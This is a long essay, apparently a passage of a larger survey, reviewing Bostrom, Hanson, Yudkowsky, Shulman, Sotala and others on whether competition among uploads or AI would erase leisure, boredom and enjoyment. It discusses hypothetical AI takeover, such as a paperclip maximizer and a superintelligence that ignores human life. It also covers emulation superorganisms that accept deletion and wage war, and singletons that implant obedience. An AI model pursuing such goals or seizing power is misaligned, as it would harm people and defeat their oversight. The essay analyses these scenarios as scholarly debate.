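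Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they reproduce by copying. But uploads would still have rivals, employers and allies to impress. Bostrom quotes the archaeologist Eric Kansa, who also counts prestige contests between nations, such as the race to land people on the Moon, as flamboyant display.

Advanced minds may also have cheaper ways to prove their worth. Lenders already give more weight to bank statements than to designer suits and Rolex watches, and an upload could hire an auditor to inspect its mind and certify its abilities. The certificate would still be expensive to fake, but an honest upload could get one for much less than the price of a party. Auditors would not even need to understand how brains work, because they could run a copy of the upload through a week of tests and report the results. A trait such as loyalty to a friend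 would be harder to certify, since it may depend on circumstances that no test reproduces.

The last reason is that costly signals need not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying great quantities of their own wealth. Bostrom thinks humor, music and poetry plausibly add something to life apart from their social effects, but he doubts that chasing fashions or macho posturing does. Future signals might be of either kind.

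Even if poetry survived as a signal, the pleasure of writing it might not. An upload that kept its human motives would probably still enjoy writing poems that impressed its neighbors, since evolution has already linked that pleasure to impressing others. A designed mind could write them only to impress, without enjoying it. Bostrom's doubts apply only to display. Play may have other uses, such as practice or recovery from work, and he does not examine whether those would remain.

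### Losing ground without dying out

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for a flourishing life, for agents who keep consciousness and interests pursued for their own sake. Their rivals are fitness-maximizers, who devote everything to gaining resources and making copies of themselves. Eudaemonic agents might die out, or they might only shrink to a negligible share of the population and its wealth, like the players in the opening example.

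Bostrom judged the milder outcome more harshly in 2004 than in 2002. In 2002, he wrote that whether it counted as a whimper depended on how much potential was lost. In 2004, he called it a disaster, because the fitness-maximizers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Strict property rights would protect what the eudaemonic agents already owned, and the agents might settle some new territory, but their more efficient rivals would reach most of it first.

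Bostrom says later in the paper that a shrinking share does not always mean such a loss. Suppose eudaemonic agents own everything in an economy worth 100 units. If robots without feelings then help it grow to 10,000 units and keep 95% of it, the eudaemonic agents' share drops to 5%, but they have 500 units instead of 100. Bostrom welcomes that kind of change because his stated goal is to maximize the total resources that eudaemonic agents possess, or at least to keep the total above zero. The disaster is therefore the gap between what they end up with and what they could have had, which population shares alone don't show.

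### Why prevention fails

Bostrom argues that fitness-maximizers would not deserve to win just because competition favored them. If a plague killed all mammals, he says, the germs' greater fitness would not make their victory a good thing. He also argues that something can be done. A society could try to keep fitness-maximizers from ever arising, or it could change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents thrive instead.

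Copying errors are easy to prevent, since uploads can check their copies, and engineers could encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that almost any random change would destroy them. But new characters can also come from growing up, from new ideas, from added abilities or from unexpected combinations of shared modules. A society could stop all of these only by banning enhancement, experiments in living and social reorganization. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

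He suggests one gentler safeguard in a footnote. Before changing itself, an upload could make a copy with the power to reverse the change within a set time. If an upgrade left the upload with no interest in its friends, and its earlier self would have hated that, the copy could undo the upgrade. This would help people who want to keep their present values, but it would do nothing about people like Hagen, whose earlier self would approve of the change.

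Prevention fails altogether because the original population already includes such people. They will multiply however accurate the copying is, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He still accepts prevention as a minor aid where it takes little effort and the danger is clear, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

### Changing what pays

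Bostrom's preferred remedy is to change the fitness function, the rules that determine which ways of life lead to more descendants. He denies that this would amount to helping the weak, because laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help decide who prospers, and no one is strong or weak apart from them. He also would not reshape every niche, since many fitness-maximizers would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans now. Only those that reduced the room left for eudaemonic agents would need restraining.

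Banning outsourcing would be a crude way to do this, because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds, so that people still outsource the tasks where it brings the largest gains.

In an invented example, the wealth of fitness-maximizers grows by 10% a year and that of eudaemonic agents by 8%, because they spend the rest on music and friends. The government taxes the maximizers' gains at a rate t and gives all the money to the eudaemonic agents. If the maximizers own a share x of all wealth, the two groups grow equally fast when:

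10 × (1 − t) = 8 + 10 × t × x / (1 − x)

This simplifies to t = 0.2 × (1 − x).

| Maximizers' share of wealth | Tax on their gains | Growth of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% | 9.8% |

The tax doesn't have to be high, and the rate needed falls as the maximizers grow richer, because more of them are paying for fewer eudaemonic agents. But the tax only preserves existing shares of wealth, so a government that waits until the maximizers own 90% will preserve only the remaining 10%. By then the taxpayers may be powerful enough to repeal the tax.

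### Why markets would not be enough

An economist might ask why eudaemonic agents need a subsidy, since governments don't usually tax investment to make people enjoy themselves today, and anyone who values art can spend their own money on it. Bostrom gives three reasons why private choices might not protect the eudaemonic way of life.

Property rights may fail because powerful fitness-maximizers could seize what others own, in a coup or through many small thefts, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favor. Theft could go in both directions, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain from it overall. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not settle who gets the unclaimed resources of space.

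Values may also drift. Suppose, to use an invented number, that one eudaemonic agent in a thousand turns into a fitness-maximizer in each copying cycle and none turns back. Even if both groups grew equally fast, the eudaemonic share would halve in about 693 cycles. It would hold steady only if the agents' preferences never changed or if just as many maximizers became eudaemonic.

The third problem is that the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they pay. Suppose a million people would each give $50 to be sure that someone will still be telling jokes in a million years, and a conservation fund could achieve this for $10 million. Each of them would gain if everyone paid $10. But a single $10 makes almost no difference, so each person spends the money on something else and the fund never starts.

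Theft would directly harm eudaemonic agents alive at the time, while an empty conservation fund would harm only those who care what happens after them. Bostrom's case for intervention is therefore much stronger for readers who already believe the distant future matters a great deal.

### War and permanent alliances

Without secure property, eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers might end up fighting. Ecology suggests that the less efficient type would die out, since both depend on the same resources. Bostrom points out that, unlike plants and animals, these agents could form coalitions, which would probably include some of each type, so a war need not set one type against the other.

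Human allies can betray each other after a victory, but more advanced minds might be able to prove that they never will, by letting others scan them or by altering their own motives. A coalition that needed more members could then offer a eudaemonic agent permanent protection in return for its support. If that coalition won, the agent would be safe even though it was less efficient than its allies.

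This concession matters because it means that greater efficiency does not guarantee final victory. Survivors would owe their survival to having been useful when coalitions were bargaining. Bostrom considers this route wasteful and dangerous, since it diverts resources to weapons, kills many of those involved and could destroy everyone. He also observes that the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and argues that it would be better to create one without the war.

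### Does it take a singleton?

A single country that taxed its fitness-maximizers would face competition from countries that didn't. In the tax example, a country split evenly between the two groups grows by 9% a year, and a neighbor with only maximizers grows by 10%. Starting from equal wealth, the neighbor would be ten times as rich after about 252 years. If uploads copied themselves quickly, these growth rates might be weekly instead of yearly, and the neighbor would gain that lead in less than five years. The first country might drop its subsidies well before then to avoid falling behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside rivals.

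Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. It might interfere very little in daily life. To keep control over space colonies, it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on to any descendants, with stricter checks as technology improved. These measures would slow growth, but as Wilson said to Hagen, there is no hurry once competition is under control.

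In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi tests the claim that nothing else would work by studying "evolutionary futures", in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. It fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. The example supports Bostrom's view that competition can impose a way of life on nearly everyone, but it doesn't show that such a life has to be joyless, since farmers went on singing and telling stories.

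Assadi lists three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defense over attack. Coordination has worked without a ruler on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licenses, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the system themselves. On a larger scale, countries agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Future powers might use better lie detection, or jointly build machines to enforce their treaties.

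Bostrom could count a sufficiently stable treaty as a singleton, since his definition includes alliances and moral codes. That makes his claim harder to refute but less informative, because "only a singleton" then means little more than "only a solution that covers everyone and lasts." Military defense is a real exception. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there could ignore the farmers taking over the mainland. If future technology made attack equally hopeless, eudaemonic agents could keep their territory and live as they liked. They would first have to acquire the territory, perhaps by postponing their enjoyment until it was safe.

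Assadi also turns the list into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that such a future is inevitable if all three safeguards are missing. Someone might give a 60% chance that there will be no world government, a 70% chance that there will be no strong coordination in that case, and a 50% chance that defense will have no lasting advantage if both are missing. The lower bound is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%. These numbers are only an illustration, and an unchosen future could still be good. But dismissing the danger requires being very confident that at least one of the safeguards will appear.

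History does not justify the same confidence about world government. Bostrom sees a long trend toward larger political units, which would end in a singleton if it continued. Assadi accepts the trend but replies that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time Earth can support life.

### The danger of lasting oppression

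At the end of the paper, Bostrom concedes that a singleton might increase other risks, including that of a permanent, oppressive global regime. His 2002 list of existential risks already included such regimes. One was a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to prevent rebellion and stops humanity from ever becoming posthuman. Another was an intolerant regime that allows only a small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain, and he included this one among scenarios with "substantial probability".

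The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, explains why a global tyranny could last longer than earlier ones. Its rulers would have no freer country to compare themselves with, and they could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind a rival. Assadi also mentions Hanson's worry that a world government would slowly decay without competition. Bostrom's singleton needs to be free of rivals to make room for art and leisure, but that would also let it be cruel or incompetent.

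To control evolution, a singleton may have to monitor who makes copies, examine minds for dangerous motives and give space colonists a desire to obey. A tyrant would want the same powers. A democratic constitution might restrain their use, but Bostrom also wants the singleton to be secure against internal challenges. That security would be disastrous if the constitution turned out to be bad, because no one could overthrow it.

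If Bostrom's scenarios and a permanently oppressive singleton would be equally bad, and every other singleton would succeed, then creating a singleton is worthwhile only if a world without one is more likely to end in one of his scenarios than a singleton is to become permanently oppressive. Bostrom estimates neither probability. His agnosticism about the default course of evolution is enough to undermine the Panglossian view, but not to show that the first probability is larger.

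He treats which policies to promote now as a separate question. Waiting is risky, since he believes that the evolutionary process may be impossible to stop once it is under way. Acting early is also risky, because the people who set up a singleton would have to choose its laws before anyone knew how uploads behave or whether hobbies slow them down. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among independent powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. Outside powers could then resist a tyrant, though each could also abandon the agreement and compete.

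## Yudkowsky, 2009: an efficient agent has no need of boredom

Hanson and Bostrom both traced the loss of these pleasures to competition. In January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that much the same thing could happen without rivals, if one powerful mind efficiently pursued a goal that didn't include variety. His *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists boredom, which most people consider a nuisance, with sympathy and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value.

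### What people get bored with

Yudkowsky begins with activities that people shouldn't find boring. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, although it repeats the same motions for a lifetime. People do get bored with playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, and slightly different colors on the screen wouldn't help. He thinks people shouldn't get bored with processes like breathing and cell division, which are too simple to vary and which more interesting activities depend on. They also shouldn't get bored with very general activities such as thinking, which leave room for endless variety. He thinks people should look for novelty between these extremes, where an activity is new if they can still learn something from it.

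Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that is never bored, because every game brings new opponents and positions. Then it becomes able to watch its own code run, and sees the same routine sort and score moves every time. He admits to a "small unreasonable fear" that understanding intelligence would spoil everything for him in the same way. He doesn't expect this to happen, partly because a mind that can edit itself could stop itself from getting bored with its own workings.

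The rest of the argument depends on boredom being a motivational proxy that made human ancestors explore. Their descendants now want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky warns against concluding that every rational agent will share this desire. Any agent has to divide its time between exploring (looking for better methods) and exploiting (using the best one it has), but it can calculate how to do this without feeling boredom.

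His example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Early on, it would put a lot of resources into finding better ways to collect materials and make paperclips. As discoveries became rarer, it would search less and produce more, always using the best method it knew. It would never tire of that method, because nothing in its goal counts against repetition.

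### When to stop searching

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a paperclip maximizer has 1,000 days left and a method that makes 100 paperclips a day. It can spend a day searching for improvements, but then it makes no paperclips that day. The first day of search raises output by 10 a day, the second by 5, and each later day by half as much as the day before. On the k-th day of search, the agent therefore gains:

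extra paperclips = 10 / 2^(k−1) × (1,000 − k)

It should search as long as this is more than one day's output.

| Day of search | Paperclips given up that day | Extra paperclips later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9,990 |
| 2 | 110 | 4,990 |
| 4 | about 118 | 1,245 |
| 7 | about 120 | 155 |
| 8 | about 120 | 78 |

The agent searches for seven days and then repeats one method for the remaining 993, making about 119,000 paperclips. An agent that never searched would make 100,000. A third agent gets bored, so after the same first week it keeps searching one day in ten. No method in this example makes more than 120 paperclips a day, so the third agent makes at most 107,280, about 10% fewer than the first agent.

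More time makes little difference to how long the agent searches. With ten million days left, it would search for 20 days instead of seven, and with only 30 days left, it would search for two. Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better because they have less time to benefit from anything they discover.

In a competitive economy, an agent that gets bored would fall behind, like the players in the opening example. But an efficient agent stops seeking variety even when it is alone in the universe.

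### A value that others can't replace

Later that month, Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) used this example to support a much larger claim, that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless human morals and "metamorals" shape it in detail. (Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to criticize and revise their own morals.) Yudkowsky expects that if any one of certain values were missing, the others would not make up for its loss.

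Yudkowsky's first case is a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. In a later interview, he described such an AI taking stars apart for raw materials to build civilizations of minds that live through the most exciting moment possible, again and again. He also imagines a mind that wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. A mind with the opposite defect would make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them. He admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. It would resemble Bostrom's society of unconscious modules, except that a market wouldn't have produced it.

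If Yudkowsky is right, Bostrom's remedy of a singleton is incomplete, because removing all rivals would not preserve music or friendship if the singleton had no use for them.

Yudkowsky's verdict on the mind without boredom depends on a view about what is good. That mind would not experience its life as repetitive, and a strict hedonist could count every replay as one more excellent moment. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to become "orgasmium", matter arranged only to feel pleasure, once everyone had dealt with the suffering of others. Another reader asked how an AI could be sure it had found the best moment. It wouldn't have to be sure, just as the paperclip maximizer stops searching on the eighth day even though it knows better methods exist, because the gain would not justify the search.

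### Rough odds for pleasure, boredom and humor

A comment under *Value is Fragile*, apparently by Yudkowsky, gives estimates, in words rather than numbers, of which human traits other minds would share.

| Trait | Aliens that evolved | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| A human kind of boredom | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humor | Low | Low |

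The comment assigns the highest probability to pleasure and pain because natural selection can more easily produce learning from rewards than planning from predicted consequences. It connects boredom to the general tendency of nervous systems to get used to things, a tendency aliens might share. The estimates for the paperclip maximizer assume that it arose from self-improving code or that careless programmers made it.

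Another reader complained that the comment gave too little reasoning and asked why it should matter whether distant descendants have a sense of humor. The complaint about reasoning is fair, particularly for the "medium" chance that a paperclip maximizer would feel pleasure and pain. Bostrom later suggested that artificial agents might not need pleasure at all. Even so, the estimates distinguish pleasure from an interest in variety, which the word "joyless" tends to conflate. A mind that felt pleasure but had no interest in variety could enjoy its life while giving up nearly everything on Bostrom's list of everyday activities.

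### Do most people want this kind of novelty?

Hanson posted the first comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, asking whether Yudkowsky had described the human concept of boredom or only his own. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning with the same approach year after year, as long as it brings money, status and sex. When they want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two years, they want it as a sign of status rather than to learn from it.

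Several readers replied that such lives only look repetitive from a distance, since the same people watch different films and eat different foods. Football players who practice their kicks are also learning, even if they wouldn't call it that. Another reader divided gamers into those who can enjoy Mario Kart thousands of times and those who need each new Final Fantasy, and proposed that the two groups split the future's resources equally. The first group could have fun for longer, because the second would need ever more complex and expensive games.

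These replies preserve the idea that people want some variety, but only by defining "learning" very broadly. If noticing a new detail on the tenth viewing of a film counts as novelty, a future that looks monotonous to Yudkowsky might contain enough novelty. Hanson's observation also makes his own 1994 scenario easier to believe. If some capable people already like doing the same job in the same way for decades, lenders could find a mind without boredom by interviewing candidates, rather than needing someone to invent one.

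His doubt does not touch the claim about the paperclip maximizer, which would stop searching after a week whatever people feel about Mario Kart.

### Is boredom useful to almost any agent?

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on these essays, disputed that claim. He argued that an agent trying to do science or build spaceships can easily get stuck repeating itself, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to try something else. Capable agents would then acquire boredom as an instrumental value without anyone programming it into them. In his view, Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer stops exploring only because the example leaves it nothing useful to discover.

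The numerical example supports him on this point. If every day of search raised output by 10 instead of half the previous gain, the agent would search for 495 of its 1,000 days. On day 495, searching would still add 5,050 paperclips to later output, while the agent would give up 5,040 that day. If gains shrank as before but conditions changed every 100 days and output fell back to 100, the agent would search for four days out of every hundred for as long as the changes continued. How much an efficient agent explores depends on how much there is to find and how long the findings stay useful, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle either.

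Tyler's own example of a gold-mining agent shows the limits of this reply. The agent, he wrote, wouldn't get bored of digging holes, but it would get bored of unprofitable scientific research. People who love science want roughly the opposite. This kind of boredom would make an agent keep investigating anything that might improve its results and drop everything else. Bostrom worried about the same pattern with hobbies. In an interview from July 2011 or earlier, Yudkowsky answered that an ideal decision-maker would indeed find a form of boredom useful, but that this form leads to a future people would consider worthless. Tyler objected that Yudkowsky had asserted this with hardly any argument.

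In a later discussion, a commenter named Jessica made a more vivid case for optimism, arguing that a paperclip maximizer would solve mathematical problems, design advanced technology, study history and perhaps play games to prepare for meeting aliens. Jessica predicted that books about its career would be more interesting than everything people have written so far. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure anyone would be there to see it, and that definitely no one would be there to be happy about it. He was much surer that there would be no happiness than the "medium" odds for pleasure would justify. But the exchange does show why useful exploration and pleasure for its own sake need separate arguments, since evidence that an agent will explore is not evidence that it will enjoy exploring.

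### Curiosity rewards in machine learning

Engineers face a practical version of this dispute when they train programs by trial and error. If a game gives points only after a long series of correct moves, a program that learns from points alone may never score any. To keep the program exploring until it finds the points, they sometimes add a curiosity reward, a bonus for reaching situations that are unfamiliar or hard to predict.

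A well-known weakness of the method is that a program given a bonus for anything unpredictable may get stuck watching random static, which is always new but from which it learns nothing. Engineers can avoid this by measuring novelty differently or reducing the bonus as the program learns.

This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's model, in which a direct liking for food helps an agent that misjudges its chances. A direct liking for novelty can likewise help a learner that can't work out the value of exploring. Yudkowsky's claim is about an ideal agent, which would need no such help, but real posthuman minds might remain far from that ideal. An agent has less need for built-in curiosity as it gets better at predicting what a search will yield. The success of curiosity rewards also doesn't show whether a program feels anything when it receives them.

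### Could competition keep minds curious?

*Value is Fragile* anticipates the objection that minds without boredom would fail to thrive and be eliminated. Yudkowsky answers that human boredom is only one algorithm that evolution happened to produce, and that most possible agents would explore only as much as was efficient. One commenter replied that this may show that a mind could lose its boredom when nothing threatens it, but not that such a mind could survive against rivals. The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky was picturing an AI that improves so quickly that it never has to compete.

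The commenter then observed that parrots, dogs, cats and humans suffer when they have nothing to do, while spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem not to. Animals in the second group are mostly small and short-lived, have many offspring and stay within a narrow range of conditions, so their species can adapt through selection. A long-lived animal in a changing environment has to learn, and boredom drives it to do so. As long as intelligent minds compete, they will keep changing one another's environment, and only those that keep learning will stay powerful. The commenter therefore recommended ensuring that competition continues, whereas Bostrom wanted a singleton to control it.

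The evidence from animals is thin, because the commenter had no direct measure of boredom and admitted to treating animals that don't move much as animals that don't mind boredom. A more serious problem is that one of the reasons for learning wouldn't apply to uploads. According to the comment, young animals have to learn partly because a mother can't pass on what she knows, but a copy of an upload would start with everything the original knew. A firm could keep a few curious minds to find better methods and fill its other jobs with copies that already know those methods and never tire of them. Competition might then preserve curiosity somewhere in the economy while removing it from nearly everyone.

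### Wei Dai's list of what would preserve each value

The cryptographer Wei Dai responded to *Value is Fragile* by sorting human values according to the conditions that would probably produce them.

| Minds likely to have the value | Examples |
|---|---|
| All intelligent beings | Power, resources |
| Minds of roughly human ability | Boredom, knowledge |
| Creatures that compete and evolve | Reproduction, survival, family |
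| Competing creatures that can't copy their minds | Individual identity, fear of death |
| Competing creatures that can't stimulate their own reward systems | Pleasure, pain |
| Creatures that reproduce sexually | Beauty, status, sex |
| Intelligent creatures that reproduce sexually | Music, art, literature, humor |
| Intelligent creatures that can't directly prove their beliefs | Honesty, reputation, piety |

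He put at the bottom values that came from accidents of the environment, such as a taste for salt and sugar, or from random drift, such as a love of Mozart. If a single AI took over, he expected the only values to survive without special effort to be power and resources. In other futures, many more might survive by themselves.

Uploads can copy their minds, they don't need sex to reproduce, and auditors might be able to check their claims. Each of these differences removes a condition that Wei Dai linked to some value. Uploads would keep their original values for a while, but if he was right about the origins of music and humor, competition would no longer protect music and humor. Boredom and curiosity would be safer, because he thought that a mind of human ability that keeps repeating itself is probably stuck with a method that is better than any slight variation but worse than something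 quite different.

Wei Dai later replied to his own comment, saying it had missed the essay's point that losing one critical value could ruin the future even if many others survived. Whether any value is that critical is a moral question, which a list of causes can't settle. In the original comment, he also doubted that human values are consistent enough to turn into a single goal. He asked what would justify giving permanent power to an agent whose goal was derived, more or less arbitrarily, from the conflicting values of people who happen to be alive now.

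### Hanson's reply in 2025

Hanson had read all the supporting essays and still rejected the conclusion of *Value is Fragile*. In 2009, he asked Yudkowsky whether it was terribly lucky that the universe produced human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky because people judge it by the values it gave them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the dispute when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarized part of the book's argument as the claim that it is hard to predict what a mind will want in new conditions from how evolution or training shaped it, just as no one could easily have predicted ice cream or contraception. On this argument, states of joy, or of anything else worth having, are rare among possible minds, so future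 AIs will probably lack them.

Hanson thinks this argument would apply equally to human descendants. They will also change through selection and training, so by the same reasoning they too would be joyless and would kill anyone weaker than themselves. Some people told him that AI is different because it may change faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He replied that culture already changes human values quickly and makes people quite pliable. He also doubted that joy is rare, that a mind's training reveals nothing about what it will later want, and that people can influence later minds only at the start.

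Hanson's comparison works against any argument that treats change itself as the danger, but *Value is Fragile* welcomes strange descendants as long as human standards guide how they change. An upload begins with those standards, while an AI trained from scratch may never have them. But selection could weaken them in uploads too, as Hanson's account of lenders and "pliable values" suggests. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect later minds to have values very different from ours, but they disagree about how much would be lost.

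Hanson's essay also prompted Falk Lieder to argue that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things such as calories. Anyone who knew this could expect new foods to trigger the detectors more strongly than older foods did. Erich Grunewald answered that this argument works for ice cream but not for poetry, comedy, chess or monasticism, which are much further removed from any simple detector. If Grunewald is right, new minds might not keep such activities, but they might develop equally unpredictable ones of their own.

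## Shulman and Sotala, 2010–2012: minds whose motives can be edited

Hanson ended his 1994 scenario at the point where people could substantially modify minds. Carl Shulman and Kaj Sotala each went further in a short work. Shulman asked what kind of group would win if its members could test, reset and rewrite copies of themselves. Sotala asked why human motives have lasted as long as they have.

At an Oxford seminar in January 2010 titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman compared groups of copied programs to social insects. He developed the idea that year in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

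### One evening off for a thousand workers

People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired, distracted or bored. A superorganism could save an emulation's state regularly and find the saved state in which it was most productive. For each short job, the group would start a copy from that state, delete it when the job was done and give its hardware to another fresh copy. For a longer job, one copy would first learn the background, and the group would then save that copy's state for further copying. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

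Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary emulation runs 24 hours a day and works for eight of them, so each hour of work takes three hours of computing. A superorganism lets one emulation sleep, see friends and play cards for 16 hours, saves it, and starts 1,000 copies that work for an hour each. This takes 1,016 hours of computing for 1,000 hours of work, so the same hardware does almost three times as much work. The next 1,000 copies can start from the same saved state without any more rest.

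In Hanson's model, a lawyer's card games could survive only if they were more profitable than making a new copy. Here, copies can be made from an emulation that has just spent an evening playing cards, so one evening can refresh them all. Every copy would remember a pleasant evening, but only one emulation would have spent time on it.

The method works only if copies don't try to escape deletion. Shulman thought some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, not identity. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer toward the view that the person dies. Shulman noted that this question is about a person's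 future self, not a copy running alongside them. But someone who fears deletion might still accept it for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

### Testing and resetting

A superorganism could test an emulation more thoroughly than the lenders in Hanson's scenario, who could only interview candidates. It could put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and watch their software as it ran. The results would apply to every later copy, since each would start with the same loyalties. Experience might still change them, so the group would delete each copy after a limited time and start a new one.

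The group could also experiment on its members. It might teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. It could also edit their software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of these edits to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive.

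Such research costs money, and a better worker that copied itself without limit would soon drive its own wages down to subsistence. Members of a superorganism could agree to make fewer copies and keep the profits, without relying on patents or courts. Carla's family of lawyers would have had the same reason to limit its numbers.

### Why superorganisms might take over

With wages near subsistence, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other emulations for hardware. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind a neighbor that didn't, a problem that Bostrom's tax on fitness-maximizers also faces. The neighbor might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its inhabitants in the retaliation. Individuals who care about their own survival would face a 90% chance of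 death, but members of a superorganism would regard the loss as ordinary deletion and use the spoils to build new hardware. If their numbers doubled every two weeks, they would recover in less than seven weeks.

Shulman concluded that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a singleton controlled evolution, and that superorganisms could help create a singleton. Rival governments could form inspection teams with copies from each side, limit the teams to short public messages, and regularly reset them so they couldn't carry secrets home. A government could also assign one loyal copy to watch each resident. That would solve Hanson's problem of finding secret uploads, but Shulman warned that it could also sustain a permanent totalitarian regime.

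### What would happen to enjoyment

Leisure disappears in this scenario because it uses computing time and most copies no longer need it. Enjoying the work takes no extra computing time and might even help. Boredom lowers productivity, so the best moment to copy an emulation could well be when it is looking forward to its task. A superorganism might then contain billions of copies that live briefly and enjoy their work.

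Editing could also eliminate pleasures by accident. Suppose a change to the software raises output by 2% but removes the ability to enjoy music. A group that tests only output and loyalty would adopt the change and lose that ability without noticing, even if enjoying music had never reduced output. Shulman feared similar losses on a larger scale, because competing superorganisms would have to accept changes that risked insanity or altered values. He thought the eventual population might seem worthless to earlier humans and emulations.

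Resetting could also protect enjoyment. Bostrom worried that eudaemonic agents would gradually become fitness-maximizers, but a saved state doesn't change over time. If the founders of a superorganism loved music and made it a shared aim, later members could test every change against it. They could keep pursuing that aim only while they had profits to spare or an agreement with their rivals. Shulman therefore recommended selecting and training the earliest emulations carefully, and he later made a more hopeful argument about agents who value enjoyment.

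### Hanson's objections

Readers of a LessWrong thread about the paper were impressed, and one called it "an object lesson in taking ideas seriously". The person who started the thread complained that Hanson had not mentioned the paper. Hanson responded in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias.

He doubted that the benefits of shared values would outweigh the drawbacks. Teams and firms achieve a good deal of loyalty, but nations achieve much less, and finding and correcting differences in a very large group might take a lot of effort. Human minds have also been evolving to work in loyal teams for a long time, so making them more loyal might make them less flexible. Copies that restart from one saved state can't easily combine what they learn in different jobs, and the best all-round worker may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

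Hanson thought property rights and contracts could provide most of the same gains. Before being copied, a mind could agree that its copy would start with certain resources and end its life when it could no longer pay for hardware. This would favor people who accept such terms peacefully, but it wouldn't require devotion to a group. He agreed that copies of one intensely trained worker could coordinate more easily, but saw no reason to expect the same of a whole civilization.

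His objections weaken the case for a world government of copies more than they show that leisure would survive. A copy that has agreed by contract to live for an hour has no more time for leisure than one that gives its life to a superorganism. His point about specialists is a better reason to expect leisure to survive, because an emulation that spends years learning a trade may need rest along the way. But once it has learned the trade, its owner can save and copy it.

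In the LessWrong discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, one reader thought Hanson's doubt that a mind's values can be separated from its other parts would, if correct, be enough to undermine Shulman's argument. That doubt counts against editing values directly, but less against testing and resetting, which don't require knowing where values are stored. Another reader suggested that a "cosmic monopolies and mergers commission" would break up any group that grew too large. Shulman answered that a commission with that much power would itself be a singleton. He added that he didn't expect emulations to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI, and had only explored what would follow if they did.

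### Sotala's list of limits

Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) is broader and more pessimistic. Organisms adapt to the regular features of their environment, and when one disappears, they eventually lose the traits that depended on it. Fish trapped in a dark cave lose their sight because those that don't waste energy on useless eyes do better. Sotala argues that storytelling, friendship, jokes and music have likewise lasted because limits on bodies, minds and surroundings made them useful, and that technology is removing those limits. People will be tempted to shed whatever they no longer need, and anyone who keeps it may lose to someone who doesn't.

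He lists six limits, roughly from least to most serious. Their removal would affect enjoyment in different ways.

| Limit today | What Sotala feared without it | Effect on enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| People lack the knowledge and willpower to satisfy all their desires in the best way | Only one choice would ever be reasonable, and people would stop feeling free | It could continue |
| Minds are separate | Minds merge and share most of their memories | Friendship loses its separate friends |
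| People can't rewrite their desires | People make themselves permanently satisfied and do little else | Pleasure continues, but most activities stop |
| Nobody can build superintelligent AI | AIs that ignore human life and property win, and turn settlements into raw material | It ends when people die |
| People can't hand all their thinking to programs | Bostrom's mindless outsourcers | It ends when consciousness does |
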